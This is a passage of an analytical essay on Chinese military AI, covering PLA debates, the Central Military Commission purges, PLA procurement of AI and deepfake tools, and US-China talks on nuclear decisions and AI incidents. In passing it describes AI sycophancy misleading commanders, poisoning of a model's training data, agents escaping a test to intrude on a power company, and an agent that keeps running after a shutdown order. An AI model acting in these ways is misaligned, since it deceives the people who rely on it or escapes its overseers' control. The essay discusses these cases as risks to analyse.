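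Concern about data has grown since then. Lim counted nine PLA Daily articles that linked AI to training data or data quality in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. One writer warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Others described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluations and poorly elsewhere. These writers treat bad data as an engineering problem or the work of an enemy. Lim found none who connected it to officers sending false reports to their superiors.

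An enemy can deliberately make the data worse. Bresnick's experts expected decoys and camouflage to fool sensors, and inputs altered to make image-recognition software misidentify objects. An intruder could also contaminate a model's training data long before the battle. The commander might never learn of this, because an army cannot be sure its networks are free of intruders.

Communications were another weak point. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its ground station, and long-range links to underwater vehicles are difficult or impossible to set up. Some writers wanted stronger networks, while others proposed giving the machines more autonomy so they would depend less on the link. Greater autonomy weakens human control when the operator already knows least, but it appeals to officers for practical reasons. A writer in the PLA Daily (2023) complained in an article on crewed and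 uncrewed vehicles fighting together that unmanned platforms still had little autonomy, and wanted them to carry out the crews' orders with relative independence.

Better testing would help with all of these problems, but the experts doubted that it could solve them. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that might arise in a war, and China lacked agreed standards for testing military AI. Several experts wanted developers to test each drone both alone and in a swarm, because a swarm can fail in ways that a single drone does not.

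In June 2026 a writer in the PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the writer blamed training methods and human feedback, and thought the danger far greater in the military than in daily life. A commander who favours an attack might receive assessments that support it and hear little about the alternatives. The writer feared that such "information cocoons" would lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

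Of these problems, sycophancy most directly undermines the rule that commanders decide. An officer using an opaque model at least knows that the reasons are missing, while a sycophantic model gives reasons that support what the officer already thinks. The commander keeps full formal authority and signs every order, but no longer has an independent opinion to compare with their own.

In November 2026 another writer in the PLA Daily made a similar argument about command as a whole. AI detects more, calculates faster and acts more precisely, which makes the battlefield look more transparent. But the writer argued that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain and is now less visible. If software fills the blank areas of a map with estimates, for example, the commander may no longer see what the staff does not know.

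### What has changed since the 2020–2022 papers

Some of the doubts Bresnick recorded are out of date. The experts described AI as "weak", suited to narrow tasks with clear boundaries and unable to reason beyond mathematical calculation. Nearly all of them wrote before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Language models can now draft plans, summarize intelligence and operate other software, and PLA researchers have begun to explore models built for military use. The complaint about missing combat data remains valid, since China has still not fought a major war.

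Most of the experts also believed that China was behind the United States in military AI. By March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues were arguing that China's programme was further along than most observers assumed. Their new evidence was thousands of PLA purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024, which *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines in detail. According to CSET's summary, the PLA requested software to support strategic and tactical decisions, including targeting. The requests don't show whether the systems work, so the earlier doubts may still apply to what suppliers deliver.

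### Whether the PLA overrates AI

In the 2023 articles, Takagi found long discussions of AI's weaknesses, which some American experts have suggested Chinese theorists overlook. The Chinese writers warned that unmanned weapons might escape control or strike first without anyone intending it, and that fighting could move too fast for political leaders and escalate before anyone could stop it. They also pointed out that ChatGPT predicts likely words and could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Takagi found much the same concerns in American writing.

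The writers favoured AI anyway because they expected it to produce new forms of warfare. According to a PLA saying, first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One argument drew on London at the start of the twentieth century, when manure from 300,000 horses seemed impossible to deal with until cars replaced the horses. The writers thought many problems of present-day warfare might similarly stop mattering once AI had changed how armies fight.

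The analogy is weak when applied to AI's own faults. Cars solved the manure problem because they do not produce manure, but an army that relies more on AI will still face deception, corrupted data and jamming, and will probably suffer more from them. Takagi himself compares the PLA's hopes with the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win wars, which failed in the Second World War. But he notes that Germany developed its ideas for tank warfare while tanks were still primitive, and used them to defeat a French army with more and better tanks.

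Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits and even aware that it may be overestimating the technology. His evidence shows only that some writers recognize the dangers. The 132 articles he studied came from many writers, and those who listed the dangers may not be the ones who predicted that AI would dominate command. Even if a newspaper publishes both views, the people who plan forces and write doctrine may act on only one.

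### What the official press can show

Lim treats the PLA Daily's repeated claim about commanders as evidence of a position the PLA has authorized and declined to revise, not of what officers privately believe. Writers could be more candid about technical matters in the journal articles Bresnick studied, but many had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could not have written about them. Self-censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism.

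The military press is even weaker evidence of practice. How much time an air-defence crew has to overrule its software, or what a drone does after losing contact, depends on secret orders and on code that outsiders cannot inspect. Official approval of an article also does not show that the military has settled on a rule. In 2026 the military press published both the claim that commanders make the final decision and General Zhu's call to automate decisions in real time. The two are compatible only if "final" refers to the larger decisions, as it did in the 2019 scheme.

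Some PLA writers do not assume that commanders will get to choose. An October 2026 article in the PLA Daily opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against commanders' will. If an enemy's machines fire within seconds, a commander who insists on approving each shot may lose. Even when there is time to intervene, the rule depends on officers having enough experience to overrule a machine. Lim points out that Xi's purges have removed the last two members of the top command who had much of that experience.

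## Party control of the armed forces and the buying of military AI

Xi's power to remove the PLA's most senior commanders comes from the Party's "absolute leadership" (绝对领导) over the armed forces. The Party enforces this leadership through its own organization inside the army. Party committees make the main decisions in larger units, and a political commissar, responsible for loyalty and discipline, works alongside the commander.

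Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, thinks the PLA lacks an effective command structure because commissars have as much power as commanders. According to The Washington Times (2025), he expects AI weapons to make the problem worse. A commander and commissar who must agree on a decision may have only seconds to do so when using air-defence software. They could agree on the rules for firing in advance, but the commissar would then have little say once the crew had switched the software on.

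The chairman responsibility system (军委主席负责制) gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, rather than its members collectively, the final say on every major military question. China's constitution has made the chairman responsible for the commission's work since 1982, and the Party added the system to its own charter in 2017. According to Lim, the system now channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff. Chinese officials write that weapons must remain under human control, and the chain of command for those weapons ends with Xi.

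### The Central Military Commission in December 2026

The commission has had seven seats since 2017. At the start of December 2026 only Xi and one general remained on it.

| Member appointed in 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled from the Party and the military |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Fell in October 2025 |
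| Li Shangfu | Member | Fell in October 2023 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled from the Party and the military |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Fell in November 2024; lost his posts in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025; Politburo member since October 2026 |

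Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists the dates on which the five men fell. Formal removal took longer for the last two, Zhang Youxia and Liu. The legislature dismissed them from their state posts on 28 August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026), and the Politburo approved the reports on their cases on 21 September. Investigators found that the two men had formed cliques, been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" and taken huge bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Some analysts have suggested that both also clashed with Xi over the pace of military modernization. Lim, writing before the official findings, considered the reasons for their removal uncertain. The findings do not settle the question, because they come from the body that removed the two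 men.

Zhang Shengmin, the remaining general, rose through the Party's side of the army. BBC's *China names new second highest-ranking general after military purge* reports that he became vice chairman days after the Party expelled nine generals. Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Zhang, a former political commissar, has led the purges. Lim notes that he has never commanded troops in the field.

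Xi has refilled some posts faster than others. In July he appointed a veteran anti-corruption officer, Zhang Shuguang, to head the military's disciplinary body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, who is responsible for planning operations, stayed empty. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders, and nearly half have interim ones. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) gives a slightly better picture. By August, newly promoted full generals were in charge of key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers apparently held many other senior roles.

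Lim wrote in August that a single full meeting of the Central Committee would be enough to rebuild the commission. The Committee met from 26 to 29 October but did not rebuild it. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but left Zhang and Xi as the commission's only members, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 expulsions from the Party on the meeting's last day. In its communiqué, the Committee credited Xi's leadership with eliminating "serious hidden dangers" (严重隐患) in the Party, the state and the army.

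This outcome supports Lim's view that Xi can tolerate the vacancies. Lim suggests that Xi either accepts some damage to readiness to secure political reliability, or regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial because he already commands through his own staff. Xi may also be waiting for the Party congress due in about a year, when he would normally choose a new commission.

Specialists whose views Lim summarizes disagree about how long the damage will last. Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have too little standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war. Rob Pierce thinks the system will keep producing reasons for purges, and that officers afraid of visible failure will script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness. Christopher Nye expects the loss of informal networks among officers to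 isolate them from one another, leaving Xi badly informed.

### Autonomy and the Party's command

The PLA treats military ethics as a political subject under the Party's guidance. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, reviewed the few PLA publications that discuss AI ethics with some authority and concluded that the PLA's main difficulty is "autonomy or control". Autonomous weapons could give the PLA capabilities that it cannot leave to its rivals. But at some point the operator must hand control to the software, and a weapon that then picks its own target is acting outside the chain of command through which the Party controls the army. Metcalf judged that PLA doctrine did not allow operators to hand over control in this way.

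Officers and military researchers published their concerns. In 2020 two writers in the PLA Daily warned that blame for a mistaken attack would be much harder to assign because responsibility would be spread across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. In 2021 the newspaper printed a debate between a writer who expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat and one who insisted that humans keep the "right to fire". Metcalf took their disagreement as a sign that the PLA had not decided the issue.

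In 2019, researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed leaks of military data, gaps in the law, and the danger of a superintelligence that evolves by itself and might end up controlling or enslaving humanity. That was five years before TC260 described AI seeking power in the first version of its Framework.

None of these writers mentioned the Party's control of the army when they discussed AI. They argued from the law of war, accountability or military effectiveness, as officers elsewhere do. Metcalf suggests that the Party's role may be too obvious to need stating, and infers its importance from how the PLA teaches ethics in general. The inference is reasonable but hard to check, because PLA authors often avoid recommending policy, which is reserved for the Party. Instead, they raise concerns by summarizing foreign research. One article on autonomous weapons from the National University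 of Defense Technology cited only foreign publications.

Metcalf expected the PLA to use AI to improve existing capabilities for the time being. Metcalf thought the PLA would probably add autonomous weapons to its arsenal once it was satisfied that it had solved the problem of control, regardless of what China had declared in public.

Autonomy could also strengthen the Party's control, a possibility that Metcalf's review largely omits. It could reduce the Party's reliance on officers, who may form cliques or pay for promotions. A drone that accepts only orders Beijing has authorized may be easier to command than an ambitious general. Using such drones would increase the risk of a machine acting outside its orders but might reduce the risk of an officer doing so. Leaders who worry more about their officers than about their software could prefer this.

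### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants is its purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. CSET used keyword searches and a language model to identify more than 9,000 requests that concerned AI, then translated them by machine. Its researchers read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. The requests covered language and image software, data collection and autonomous vehicles, among other things. The February 2026 study focused on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and found requests for AI in every domain of war.

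For command, the PLA wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wanted help setting military objectives and allocating resources. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, including submarines by sonar and satellites by their orbits. Fewer were for assessing damage after a strike.

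The PLA also asked for tools of persuasion. One request was for a library of fake material, built from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with software to replace faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, where the audience would presumably be Chinese citizens.

Several requests concern control over people rather than machines. The PLA wanted software that could recover deleted data from phones, search WeChat and Alipay records for signs of gambling, and screen thousands of people's online posts. Another system would score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. CSET could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or foreign spies. If they were soldiers, the PLA was buying AI partly to do a commissar's job of finding people who might be unreliable because of debt or blackmail.

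Most of the contracts were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. CSET interprets this as a sign of rapid experimentation with low expectations for any one project. It found no requests for major weapons. Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some new companies, although the PLA also asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. Other requests specified advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, so part of the programme depended on technology that China does not control.

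The collection contains no classified documents and does not show which systems the PLA adopted. CSET did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or served several purposes. The documents are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual ones, so other researchers cannot easily check the examples.

### AI in place of distrusted officers

In *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2 March 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul use this evidence to argue that China's political and military leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that an enemy would outmatch it in a fast-moving conflict. They argue that software that anticipates an opponent's movements could compensate for officers' lack of combat experience, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

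They consider this dangerous because a commander who relies too heavily on computer analysis may misread a military or diplomatic signal, such as a naval exercise meant only as a warning. Some of the requested systems draw on public information, which an enemy can falsify by flooding social media or interfering with commercial satellite images. An attempt to confuse Chinese software could then cause an escalation that neither side intended.

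The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants software to support decisions, but weaker evidence of why. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also use such systems, and CSET acknowledges that many militaries are developing them. Leaders who trusted their officers completely might make the same requests. The PLA's own complaints about the "five incapables" among its commanders are better evidence of the motive. The PLA published the requests before He, Zhang Youxia and Liu fell from power, so it cannot have been seeking software to replace them.

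Distrust of officers can mean doubt about their ability or about their loyalty, and the two call for different systems. Advice can help an inexperienced general, but a disloyal one can ignore it. To deal with disloyalty, leaders in Beijing would need software that lets them see what units are doing and direct them without relying on the general. The command systems in CSET's study mostly help officers decide, and the study refers to a lack of trust in officers' "decision-making skills".

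In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (October 2025), Nouwens argued that if corruption persisted in the high command, leaders might seek AI for command to overcome potential disloyalty. The official findings against Zhang Youxia and Liu, less than a year later, met that condition. Nouwens also reported that PLA researchers see AI command of the battlefield as a distant prospect, held back by political risk, bias and a lack of trustworthy data.

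In an earlier article, *China bets big on military AI*, Bresnick suggested that the Party's centralized decision-making could limit the PLA's use of such systems. An officer who must wait for a superior's approval gains little from software that produces an answer in seconds.

Lim's first objection is that the PLA has never publicly accepted the idea of AI standing in for officers, which gets almost no support in its newspaper. Lim argues that if Xi is using AI as a substitute for officers he distrusts, there is reason to doubt it will work, because he is imposing it on an institution that publicly holds the opposite view.

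That is a modest obstacle, because Xi does not need the newspaper's agreement to buy software, and officers can keep affirming the commander's authority while leaving more of the planning to software. An acting commander who is unsure of keeping the post may find it safer to approve the software's plan than to defend a different one. The commander would still make the final decision, as the newspaper requires. Officers' resistance would matter more if they refused to use the systems or quietly worked around them, but an official newspaper is unlikely to report either. Lim acknowledges that the conflict between doctrine and purchases does not prove that substitution will fail.

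### False reports from frightened officers

Lim's second objection, that AI systems would rely on false reports, would apply even if every officer welcomed AI. Suppose that a brigade has 100 armoured vehicles and only 60 of them run. Its commander, who has watched superiors disappear, reports that 90 are ready. Staff officers enter that figure in a database, and a planning system assigns the brigade a task that requires 80 vehicles. The system has calculated correctly from a false number, and its neat plan gives the leadership more confidence than the nervous commander's word would. If engineers later train a model on years of such reports, it will learn a false picture of what Chinese units can do.

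The danger depends on where a system gets its data.

| Use | Main source of data | Exposure to false reports by officers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning operations and supply | Readiness, logistics and personnel records | High |
| Simulation based on past exercises | Reported training results | High |
| Predicting political events | News, social media and business data | Low; an enemy can plant false information |
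| Recognizing targets, tracking submarines | Cameras, radar, sonar and satellites | Low; decoys and scarce data remain problems |

Lim mainly distinguishes between systems that rely on human reports and those that rely on sensors. An inflated readiness report does not change sonar data. The objection therefore does not apply to much of the PLA's programme, including most of the targeting software that CSET found. Lim thinks it applies most to the tools that leaders want as a remedy for weak commanders. But the software for predicting world events, one of the main kinds of command software in CSET's study, draws largely on public sources, so frightened officers would do it little harm, though the enemy might.

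PLA leaders know that units send false reports. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". They also warned against incomplete implementation of the chairman responsibility system, so an officer could get into trouble for lying about readiness or for seeming insufficiently loyal. Whether fear makes officers lie more or less depends on which offence they think their superiors are more likely to punish.

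The PLA Daily covers data for AI and false reporting separately. About 340 articles in Lim's collection link AI to training data, data quality or related subjects. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. The term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but these numbers are small, and the new regulations alone might account for the increase.

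Well over a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but none connects the purges, or the fear they cause, to bad data in military AI. Lim repeated the search with several combinations of terms for false reporting, pressure and contaminated data, and found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws.

Lim offers two explanations for the silence. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it because they would be blaming Xi's own campaign, or they may not have seen it. Published sources cannot show which is true, but Lim's argument does not depend on the answer, since the PLA cannot use its main newspaper to correct a problem that it cannot discuss there. The PLA could still work on the problem in classified studies. A keyword search might also miss a writer who made the point indirectly, for example by describing how fear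 distorted reports in a foreign army. Metcalf found similar indirection in PLA writing on ethics.

Nobody has shown publicly that false reports have damaged a Chinese military AI system. Lim infers the damage from the incentive to lie, the official warnings about fabricated results and the PLA's interest in software that would use such results. Engineers could reduce the risk by checking reports against sensor data. For instance, maintenance computers in the brigade's vehicles would show that 40 of the vehicles had not moved for months. Such checks would need either the cooperation of the officers whose false reports they might expose or a headquarters willing to collect the data without those officers.

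## Agreements with the United States on nuclear decisions and AI incidents

Xi and President Joe Biden, in Lima for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, agreed on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A White House official told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

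The governments published separate summaries instead of a joint text. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dawn, that the official Chinese summary echoed the American one on nuclear weapons, so the claim of an agreement does not depend only on the American account. The American summary's sentence on nuclear weapons appears in a paragraph on AI safety but does not mention AI. In the next sentence, the leaders ask for military AI to develop "in a prudent and responsible manner".

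### Gaps in the nuclear statement

Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not promise any particular action or arrange verification. Inspections would be difficult in any case, because a program that recommends a launch may differ from one that orders it by only a few lines of code. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so officials had no regular meeting at which to work out the details.

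The statement covers only one step in a nuclear crisis.

| Step | What AI might do | Covered by the 2024 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify a satellite signal as a missile launch | No |
| Decision support | Estimate losses and rank possible responses | No |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Order the launch | Yes; a human must decide |
| Conventional attack | Choose targets, including some near nuclear forces | Only by the general request for prudence |

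Suppose a satellite records a flash over the Pacific and software classifies it as a missile launch. A second program predicts where the missile will land and recommends a response. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the country's leader may have ten minutes to decide. The leader makes the decision, as Xi and Biden agreed, but has little to base it on except the output of the two programs.

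Conventional weapons could start a nuclear war even if no machine decides to use a nuclear weapon. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If American targeting software selected a DF-26 launcher for a conventional strike, the strike might destroy a nuclear weapon, and Beijing could interpret the strike as the start of an attack on its whole nuclear force.

### Why Chinese experts worry about escalation

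Chinese experts fear that AI will leave leaders too little time to think and will make China's nuclear forces easier to destroy.

The first fear appears in the PLA Daily's 2023 warnings about fighting that moves too fast for political leaders. If both sides' software responds to an attack within seconds, a clash between two patrols could spread to air bases and ships before either government understands how it began.

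The second fear is that AI could weaken China's nuclear deterrent by making its missiles easier to find. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its missiles would survive one. It has long relied on hiding them on mobile launchers, in tunnels and aboard submarines. AI software can search satellite images for launchers much faster than human analysts can, and underwater drones with better sonar processing might follow submarines. An enemy could then hope to destroy most of the missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest with missile defences.

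This would be dangerous even if the enemy did not find every launcher. If Chinese leaders merely doubted that their missiles would survive, they would have reason to build more of them, move them early in a crisis or launch them sooner.

Western writers mostly worry about false positives, in which a computer reports an attack that is not happening. In *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, argued that Chinese strategists are also very worried about false negatives, in which their systems miss a real attack by fast or stealthy weapons. That worry gives China a reason to add AI to its early-warning systems, even though the experts in Bresnick's study considered opaque software especially risky there.

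### AI in China's nuclear command

China publishes almost nothing about how its nuclear command works. The US Defense Department says in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", in which it would detect an incoming attack and launch its own missiles before the attack landed. This posture requires very fast processing of satellite and radar data. AI would be useful for that, but the posture is not evidence that China already uses AI this way.

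The PLA has requested software for tracking submarines and satellites, which could help it find another country's nuclear forces or warning systems. But the unclassified requests alone cannot show whether the PLA has asked for AI in its own nuclear command. No public evidence shows that China has let a machine order a nuclear launch.

Chinese military writing mostly agrees with the 2024 statement. Even the 2019 proposal to let AI choose tactical targets reserved decisions on mass-casualty weapons for humans. However, Li Minghai thought neural networks might one day make strategic decisions.

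In China, human control over nuclear weapons means control by the Central Military Commission, where Xi has served with only one general since early 2026. If both countries observe the 2024 statement, it prevents a machine from making the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not ensure that anyone near Xi has the experience to notice when a warning looks wrong or feels safe enough to tell him.

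### The state visit of September 2026

Under President Donald Trump, the two governments shifted their talks from nuclear weapons to AI accidents and misuse. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks excluded chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

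China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first dialogue on AI and said it took place within the regular trade talks, according to CCTV News. Trade and finance officials therefore led it. The meeting was easy to arrange because He and Bessent were already meeting about tariffs, but neither man commands troops or regulates AI laboratories.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced the results separately, China in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the United States in a White House fact sheet. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet.

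| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement in the announcement |

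The two governments' commitments match, but their terms for AI differ. "Superintelligence" usually means a future AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American reader could think the dialogue covers only machines beyond human control, when it also covers existing chatbots and hackers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's account that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". A few days later, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of "the first AI Dialogue".

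The difference is mostly harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology. It would matter if they drew up rules, because a duty to report "SI incidents" could cover every serious AI failure or only failures of the most advanced systems.

### What the incident channel might do

Bessent wanted China and the United States to agree on procedures for the main dangers, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state hackers, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). He cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which he blamed on OpenAI's managers rather than the agents, and said laboratories could slow their research at any time.

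A channel could help the two governments handle a similar intrusion between their countries. For example, an American company's agents might escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States but be unable to tell whether American spies had ordered it. Washington could use the channel to report that the agents had escaped, name the affected systems and explain how to stop them. Without that message, China might mistake the escape for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

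China would still have to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack could falsely blame a runaway AI agent, so a warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim complained or included technical evidence that the victim could check. Companies may be reluctant to release such evidence because it could expose how their models work.

The governments did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would tell the other. The earlier American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but a government may not know in the first hours whether an incident poses such a threat.

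Crisis communication also depends on officials taking the call. China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis begins. Routine reports of small failures would give officials practice and help them recognize an unusual message.

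Trump and Xi made a separate agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with an autonomous weapon could fall under either channel. If a software error caused a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship, the two navies would need to talk to each other within minutes rather than go through finance officials.

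The White House also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has founded an international organization for AI and wants the United Nations to lead in setting AI rules, so the two governments already disagree about what the dialogue should work toward.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Before the next round, Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go beyond exchanging views. It could help both countries find models with hidden dangerous abilities, though each might worry about showing the other how to build such abilities or pass its tests.

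Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi asked the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reported that Trump asked for cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence").

The next day Bessent announced a larger result on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as ruling out any major operation "without a human being involved".

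Xinhua's account includes no agreement on military AI. Xi's sentence about human control could cover weapons but does not mention them, and he had used almost the same words about AI in general in July. Both governments published the point about nuclear decisions in 2024, whereas the specific promise in 2026 rests on an American official's television interview, which is weaker evidence of what China accepted.

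Even Bessent's version of the understanding would allow drones to choose every target, because a human who ordered the operation to begin would count as "involved". The word "major" also leaves out small attacks, which can start a war too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 statement is narrower but clearer, because it concerns one kind of weapon and one decision.

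The results of the dialogue itself are harder to find. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials, a shared testing method, a definition of an incident or a working channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase missing from Xinhua's account, but did not describe any. It added that Trump and Xi had not discussed what superintelligence meant. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

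The officials may have met privately, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced a full round. Xinhua does report that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for their overall relations, which could include AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

In the month it agreed to the dialogue, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow the development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in an essay on 12 September that swarms of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

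Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also describes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that treated the essay as an attempt to hold China back. In these remarks, Guo rejected Amodei's approach to China more clearly than he rejected a slowdown. *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (SEJ, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports a broader refusal by Chinese political leaders and commentators close to the government.

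The American government was not offering a slowdown either. The day before Guo spoke, Trump played down the calls for one, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing was responding to company executives, who could not commit the United States, or even their American competitors, to a slowdown.

*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that, over the following weeks, Ambassador Xie urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and wanted the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of running an arms race. The Chinese news site Jiemian reported that on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning likewise objected to closed groups and ideological lines.

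Some Chinese experts object more fundamentally to slowing AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount," though he was not announcing state policy. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, writes that the experts want innovation to continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation.

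### Whether China can reject a slowdown and demand human control

A Chinese official could defend both positions. Human control means people can direct and stop a system, and slower development does not by itself provide that. A laboratory could take two years instead of one to train a model and still build an agent that keeps running after a shutdown order. Better tests and limits on an agent's permissions address this problem directly.

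If both countries slowed AI development while the United States kept its lead and its chip restrictions, China would remain behind for longer. Neither country can reliably check what the other trains in its data centres, so a government that kept its promise could fall behind one that cheated. Amodei called for both pacing and continued curbs on China in the same essay, which gave Beijing reasonable grounds for suspicion.

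China's own documents can be used to argue that it is inconsistent. In July, Xi tied the pace of safeguards to the pace of AI, and in September TC260 warned that AI's self-acceleration might exceed human control. If developers cannot improve their safeguards as fast as their models, slowing model development is the main option left. Anyone who insists that AI must always remain under human control but refuses to slow down in that situation is putting development ahead of control.

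Chinese officials have not said what would make them slow AI development. Ambassador Xie's "brakes" are of little use if nobody is allowed to apply them, and Gao's phrase "one concern or another" seems to cover even a serious warning. The 2026 Framework does not name any AI capability that would require a developer to stop.

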